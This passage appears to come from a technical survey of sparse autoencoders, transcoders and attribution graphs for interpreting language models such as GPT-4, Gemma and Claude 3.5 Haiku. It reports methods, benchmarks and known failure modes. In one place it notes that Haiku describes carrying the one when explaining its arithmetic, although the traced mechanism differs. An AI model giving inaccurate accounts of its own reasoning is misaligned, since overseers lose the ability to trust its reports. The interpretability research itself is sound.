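The slope of this expression is −2(1 − f) + 0.2, which is zero at f = 0.9. The SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but it underestimates the activation because a smaller f lowers the penalty. In this simple case the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every activation, so 0.2 becomes 0.1 and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

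The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active units, but it also reduces their strength. A fixed penalty of 0.2 for each active unit would avoid this problem, because it is the same for every positive f, so the best choice is f = 1. But gradient descent can't use a fixed penalty directly, since the penalty jumps at f = 0 and its slope is zero everywhere else. The main SAE variants get around this in different ways.

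Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder in two. One part, the gate, decides which units are active, and the other estimates how strongly:

f = gate(x) × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag),

where gate(x) is 1 for units that the gate switches on and 0 for the rest. The L1 penalty applies only to the values that the gate uses for its decision. To make those values informative, the loss has an extra term that requires them to rebuild x through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two parts share most of their weights, so a gated SAE is hardly larger than an ordinary one, although each training step needs up to 50% more computation.

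In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for the same quality of reconstruction, and their reconstructions showed no shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then corrected the activation strengths of an ordinary SAE without changing its directions. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with the gated SAE, so the L1 penalty must also have led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions. In blind ratings of 342 features, gated features were rated slightly easier to understand, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.06).

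JumpReLU SAEs use a single encoder with a threshold θ for each unit. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. In the pentagon of five overlapping features, the bias that removed the neighbours' false readings of 0.31 also reduced the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. A threshold of 0.35 would remove the false readings and leave the correct one at 1.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with a fixed penalty for each active unit. To get a usable slope during training, they treated each jump as a short, steep ramp around the threshold. They proved that this estimates how the average loss over many inputs changes with θ, which is smooth even though the loss on any one input is not. On Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs with the same number of active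 features. The main drawback was that a few units, fewer than 0.06% of a 131,000-unit dictionary, each responded to more than a tenth of all tokens and tended to be hard to interpret.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active units directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked for shrinkage by holding the set of active units fixed and searching for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's activations for ordinary SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. In the later comparison on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were as good as TopK SAEs or slightly better.

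Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed k is unlikely to suit every token, since some tokens probably involve more features than others. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced later in 2024, fixes only the average number of features per token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with values of 5, 4 and 3 on the first and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 1 on the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

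Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues presented in 2025, address splitting instead of shrinkage. They train nested dictionaries simultaneously, so that, for example, the first 1,000 units, the first 4,000 and all 16,000 must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The early units have to stay general because the smallest dictionary has too few units for specialised ones, while later units can add detail. The design also aims to reduce absorption (discussed in a later section), where a specialised feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

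### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

By the spring of 2024, two companies had applied SAEs to their commercial models. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reports several features related to flattery, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

They also used features for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. When they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature's direction has a strong and specific effect on the output. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the feature never reaches such a high value in normal operation. Researchers have since used benchmarks to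 compare steering with SAE features to simpler methods.

About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a TopK dictionary of 16 million units for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Dead units had become a serious obstacle at this scale. Only 12 million of the 34 million units in Anthropic's largest dictionary were alive, and in OpenAI's own experiments up to 90% of units died without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's and adding a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Their dictionary had about 15 million live units, more than Anthropic's, which was twice as large.

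Gao and colleagues also showed why the usual measure of recovered loss is misleading. It compares a reconstruction with deleting the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. Their GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure. They proposed instead measuring the compute needed to train a model to the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

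Better reconstruction isn't enough by itself either. A dictionary with unlimited units could assign one to every possible activation vector and rebuild each perfectly with a single active unit, yet explain nothing. The researchers therefore also tested how well the best single unit did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. They also removed units one at a time from a GPT-2 small dictionary and measured how widely the effects spread over the vocabulary. Removing an SAE feature effectively changed 10–14% of the token logits they examined, while removing one coordinate of the residual stream changed about 60%. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests.

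The features found in GPT-4 were still far from a complete list. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that many features were still hard to interpret and that a full map of a leading model might require billions or trillions of them.

Most researchers can't afford to train dictionaries on this scale, so a lot of later work has relied on publicly released ones. OpenAI released its SAEs for GPT-2 small, along with a viewer for the GPT-4 features. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in 2024, with JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

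### Automatic labels and their scores

Nobody can read through examples for 16 million features, so researchers have language models write the labels. Most procedures follow one that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed for neurons in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
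2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations, and ask it what the feature responds to.
3. Give the answer to a second model, GPT-3.5, and have it predict the feature's activation on every token of ten new fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the label's score.

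The score depends heavily on which text fragments are used in the third step. If the fragments include only strong activations, a label can score well while describing just one of a feature's meanings. Random text would be the fairest test in principle, but a typical SAE feature is active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so a small random sample may not activate it at all. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting examples according to how common they would be in ordinary text. Almost all the weight then fell on tokens where the feature was inactive, so a label could score well if the predictions based on it were zero nearly everywhere, and even a few false alarms ruined its score. For their main results, they instead used samples from the whole range of activations.

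Gao and colleagues argue that the usual scores favour labels that are too broad. In their example, a feature responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" gets a high score. Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a text and the feature is active on ten of them. The label has 100% recall because it covers all ten, but only 10% precision because it also covers 90 cases where the feature is inactive. A scoring sample made up of strong activations and random text will rarely include those 90 cases. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because their features become more specific. One remedy, which Bricken and colleagues used, is to include examples where the token that most activates the feature appears in other contexts.

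Measuring precision properly would take far more text, which would be expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting the activations of 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Gao and colleagues therefore used cheaper labels made of short token patterns, in which some positions match any token. A computer can check these patterns against any amount of text. By this test, TopK features had at least 1.5 times the recall of ordinary SAE features, with only slightly lower precision.

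They then tested labelling and reconstruction together. They replaced the SAE's real activations on GPT-2 small with the activations that the labels predicted, fed these to the decoder, and measured how well the language model still worked. The labels preserved more of its performance than a simple table of which token follows which. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better, but the labels were patterns that can't express anything more complex than short sequences of words.

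## Circuits made of features

A dictionary of SAE features lists things that a model may represent, but it doesn't show how the model computes one from another. Researchers had tested the connections in the circuits of 2022 and 2023, but those circuits were made of attention heads and MLPs, which are hard to describe because they do many things. From 2024, researchers combined the two approaches by looking for circuits whose parts are learned features.

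### Patching features instead of components

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treated SAE features as if they were part of the model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. An SAE never rebuilds an activation x perfectly, so they kept the remainder as a separate term:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε.

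The error term ε is the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct, which here was between 1% and 15% of the variance. With ε included, the sum equals x exactly and the model behaves as before. Researchers can then patch any feature's activation f_i, or ε, as they would the output of an attention head.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, so patching the features one by one would have taken too many runs. Marks and colleagues instead estimated their effects with attribution patching. They averaged the gradient over ten points, much as in EAP-IG, because ordinary attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They kept every feature and error term whose estimated effect passed a threshold, then scored the connections between them in a similar way.

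Marks and colleagues tested their circuits mainly on subject–verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison favours the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which holds a whole vector, while a neuron holds one number. When the error nodes for the residual stream were removed, the feature circuits' best performance fell severely. The ablation results don't have this problem. Even with every error node left in place, ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons.

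The researchers also examined sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause about the managers and carry the information about "athlete" to the end of that clause. The researchers limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, but this smaller circuit recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

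### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a feature circuit to change a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

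The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 features. The researchers read examples of text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero. They then retrained the edited classifier on the original, biased data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
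|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would agree with it 50% of the time. The edited and retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although the researchers never used labels that separated profession from gender. They couldn't repeat the procedure with neurons, because almost none were interpretable. The neurons in the table are the 55 that mattered most for predicting gender on the balanced set, and removing them still worked less well.

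This is good evidence that the features isolated the cue better than neurons did in this small model. It is weaker evidence that people could find a cue they weren't expecting, since the researchers had built the dataset around gender. The method would also fail if the cue lay mostly in the error terms, which have no readable meaning.

### Why transcoders give fixed weights

A feature circuit of this kind describes connections on a particular set of inputs. An SAE feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the gradient from one feature to the other changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt may show that this feature activates a certain later feature, but it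 can't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish surname feature always does.

Their solution was to replace the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE,

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

y′ = W_d f + b_d,

but x is now the MLP's input and y′ has to match the MLP's output. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − y′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The nonlinear step no longer lies between the features, because each feature has a single ReLU of its own.

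Suppose every MLP has a transcoder. When feature i in an early layer is active at strength f_i, it adds f_i d_i to the residual stream, where d_i is its decoder vector. Feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e_j. If we hold the scale of layer normalisation fixed, feature i therefore contributes

f_i × (d_i · e_j)

to feature j's value before the ReLU. Only f_i depends on the prompt. If d_i is (0.6, 0.8) and e_j is (2, 1), the weight d_i · e_j is 2 on every input, so feature i contributes 6 when its activation is 3, and 1 when its activation is 0.5. This is a virtual weight, like the ones Elhage and colleagues calculated between attention heads. For a path through a head, the contribution is

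attention weight × f_i × (e_jᵀ W_O W_V d_i),

where the attention weight also depends on the prompt.

Researchers can work out what activates a feature without looking at any text. They multiply its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

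Transcoders seem about as interpretable as SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features.

### A replacement for every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

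a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

y′^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} a¹ + W_dec^{2→ℓ} a² + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ.

Here a^ℓ holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and y′^ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. The design shortens circuits because models often amplify the same information in many consecutive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

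Swapping these features in for all the MLPs produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, the two models disagreed half the time, so the replacement is a poor guide to any single answer the original gives.

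Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt. They add the reconstruction error at every layer and position as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The local model then matches the original model's output exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

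### From the replacement model to a graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w(s→t) adds up every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, both straight along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. Because all these paths are linear, a target's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. If a feature has incoming edges of 4, 1.5 and −0.5, that value is 5. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the replacement model accounts for them.

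Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, the three edges become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths. If N is the matrix of shares, the totals are

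N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.

The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers then group similar nodes by hand, such as three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts. None of the automated grouping methods they tried was good enough, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement.

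Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Anthropic later released an open-source library for finding these circuits, along with example graphs that nobody had yet analysed.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

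In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads to the answer without going through the Texas features.

After settling on labels and groups for the features, Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. They suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model name something that wasn't a capital.

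For the swap experiment, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the corresponding California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This swap is the same kind of test as an interchange intervention in causal abstraction, with the state as the intermediate variable, except that the researchers took the variable from the graph instead of proposing an algorithm first. The result is strong evidence that the model can use a separate representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't measure how much the ordinary answer depends on that route rather than the shortcut. In similar swaps with places that weren't US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

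### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. These features influenced words before the rhyme, such as "like". Changing them affected the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break. The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This is good evidence of planning in those poems, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have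 missed them or the model may not have planned.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit with a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so this explanation is only approximate.

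The same 6-plus-9 feature was also active when the model predicted the publication years of academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

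These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their best cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Attention remains unexplained

Many of the failures come from freezing the attention patterns. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has only edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It omits the matching of the current "Aunt" with the one before "Sally", which is the step that makes an induction head work. The methods of 2021 could explain this step in a two-layer model, so here the newer method is less informative. Multiple-choice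 questions cause the same problem. If the model answers "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model identified option B as correct.

In principle, features can explain attention too. In the attention score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, both vectors are sums of features. Multiplying out, and leaving aside baselines and errors, gives one term for each pair:

Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (d_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_n).

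Here f_m is the activation of a feature at the attending position, and g_n is the activation of a feature at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position, each of a head's attention scores is a sum over 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case no single head's pairs would make sense alone. In 2026 other researchers used a coarser version of this sum, whose terms come from the outputs of token embeddings, heads and MLPs in earlier layers. This gives far fewer pairs, but it returns to components whose meaning was hard to state.

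### Whether the original model works the same way

A second group of failures comes from the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also include only active features by default, but an inactive feature can be decisive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers, researchers have to know what kept those features off.

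The replacement model could also compute the right activations in a different way from the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the version with one transcoder per layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version can't show this because it merges the repeated steps. If the original model works this way, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

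Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem in two ways. First, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which features affect which. Second, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement got much worse over further layers, especially for the size of the effects, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

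Some of the supporting interventions are also weaker tests than they seem. To avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice, the researchers fix the outputs of all MLPs up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that any direct edge within that range shows the predicted effect. The informative results are the indirect effects and the change in the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important check. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is one such result.

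### Weights between features that never interact

Each attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas transcoders were meant to provide weights that apply to all prompts. But features with overlapping directions have weights between them even when they are unrelated, as in the pentagon of the toy model. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Even among the very largest positive weights, a substantial share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

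Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

(average of a_i a_j / average of a_j) × weight from i to j.

More of the top connections then made sense, but some connections with tiny weights ranked high only because their features often occur together. The filter also hides inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as that other feature.

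They suspected that the unused weights were interference from this overlap. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson showed this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

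Their example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Badly learned features can't explain this weight, because it connects a token to a logit without passing through the transcoder.

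To sort useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions in either direction, which they estimate as

½ × average of Var_p(a),

where a is the weight's contribution to each logit and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. Suppose one weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5. On that input its score is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Another weight adds 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and its score is only about 0.00045. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from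 "IN".

A weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it was helpful. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text were sensible and helpful, but a feature for French word endings had large, harmful weights to Arabic script. The most effective weights were consistently helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. That still leaves roughly 50 million weights to explain a model with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1%, about the size of the original model, badly hurt performance. A better filter probably wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that tokens and transcoder features may be the wrong units for a compact description of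 the whole model. Groups such as languages or parts of speech might need far fewer connections.

### Learning connections from activations

The regression method of Yin and colleagues avoids the weights altogether. If two layers have dictionaries of 16,384 features each, there are 268 million possible connections between them. The method records the features' activations on many inputs, as matrices Z_i for the earlier layer and Z_j for the later one, and finds the matrix A that minimises

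‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in A).

The penalty works as it does in an SAE and sets most connections to zero. The order of the layers determines the direction of each connection. Yin and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also used the learned circuits to help a classifier generalise to a new kind of data. The accuracy was comparable to that of earlier methods, and the method needed much less computation.

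The result is one circuit for a whole task, whereas attribution graphs differ from prompt to prompt. The method should avoid much of the interference that Turner and colleagues found, because two features that are never active together are unlikely to get a strong positive connection. But regression detects only correlation, so the method can connect two features that both respond to legal documents, even if the earlier one has no influence on the later one.

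## Where learned features misdescribe the model

A circuit made of SAE features is only as accurate as the features in it. Researchers have found several ways these features can be wrong, and they disagree about whether better training could fix these errors.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction makes a language model worse, in GPT-4's case by as much as training it with a tenth of the compute would. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small, and their results show how much a larger dictionary helps. The last two columns give the recovered loss relative to setting the activation to zero or to its average.

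| Units | Squared error | Recovered, against zero | Recovered, against average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Each fourfold increase in size lowered the error by less than the one before.

Some of the error in small dictionaries comes from missing features. A dictionary with 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure", but one with 768 units had nothing similar. On text where this unit was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The larger dictionary had 657 units with no close match in the smaller one.

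Adding units to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not remove all of its reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder that it can't. A new SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well than one trained on the linear part, and its features were less interpretable. The remainder therefore probably contains fewer undiscovered features of the kind SAEs can find than the linear part does. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. This targets the errors that matter for predictions, but an SAE could also preserve the output through computations that the original model doesn't use.

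A low error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

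The test is hard because the data had only 100 dimensions, while recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 101 by the compressed-sensing estimate k ln(n/k), ignoring the constant. But TopK succeeded in the simpler setting, so recovery was possible there, and the explained variance did not reveal that the other designs had failed.

### Absorption

Some SAE features don't respond to every input their labels describe. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a unit in a Gemma Scope SAE that seems to detect words starting with S but does not respond to "short". A separate unit for "short" responds instead and carries the information about the first letter. The researchers call this absorption.

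An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by building a general feature into the unit for a more specific one. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, so that the activation at "short" is s + t. With one unit for each direction, the SAE must activate both at strength 1, and an L1 penalty with weight λ comes to 2λ. If the "short" unit instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, the SAE can activate that unit alone at strength √2. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. A penalty on the number of active units would also fall, since one unit is active instead of two.

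The change has no downside elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S and the SAE never has to represent "short" without also representing "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with SAEs trained on four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a second, more common one, the unit for the common feature did not activate when the rarer one was present.

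In the Gemma model, the "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for "starts with S" as the main unit's direction was. But the unit was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablation showed that the model got the first letter of "short" from this unit. Ablating the unit strongly reduced the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from it.

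Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main units do not activate at all and one other unit clearly dominates. All their evidence concerns spelling. The same fault would matter more in a unit meant to detect deception, which could miss one kind of deception entirely even though the examples that activated it all looked correct.

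Making the SAE less sparse doesn't solve the problem, because the first-letter units then miss fewer words but respond to more words that start with other letters. Matryoshka SAEs and *Tree SAE* (2026) instead build a hierarchy of general and specific features into the dictionary. It is hard to tell how much these designs help. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than assumed, so a small improvement on them is weak evidence of a better SAE.

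### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They asked whether SAEs find "canonical units", a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The missing "make sure" unit shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Large dictionaries combine features as well as splitting them, so some of their units can be broken down further.

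Training favours combined units because fewer units then need to be active at once, which is also why it favours a single unit for "the" in physics texts. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes. If each colour and each shape has its own unit, there are six units, and a blue square activates two of them. Giving each combination its own unit takes nine units, of which a blue square activates only one, but these units no longer show that colour and shape are separate.

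Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-unit dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke the unit for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given labels for the parts, a language model picked the original unit from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

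The parts are meaningful, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein unit may therefore also contain something specific to Einstein, and the experiment doesn't show that the model builds its representation of him from these parts. Leask and colleagues don't propose a way to find the correct dictionary size. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

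### Different random seeds

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched units one to one and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 32,000 units, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

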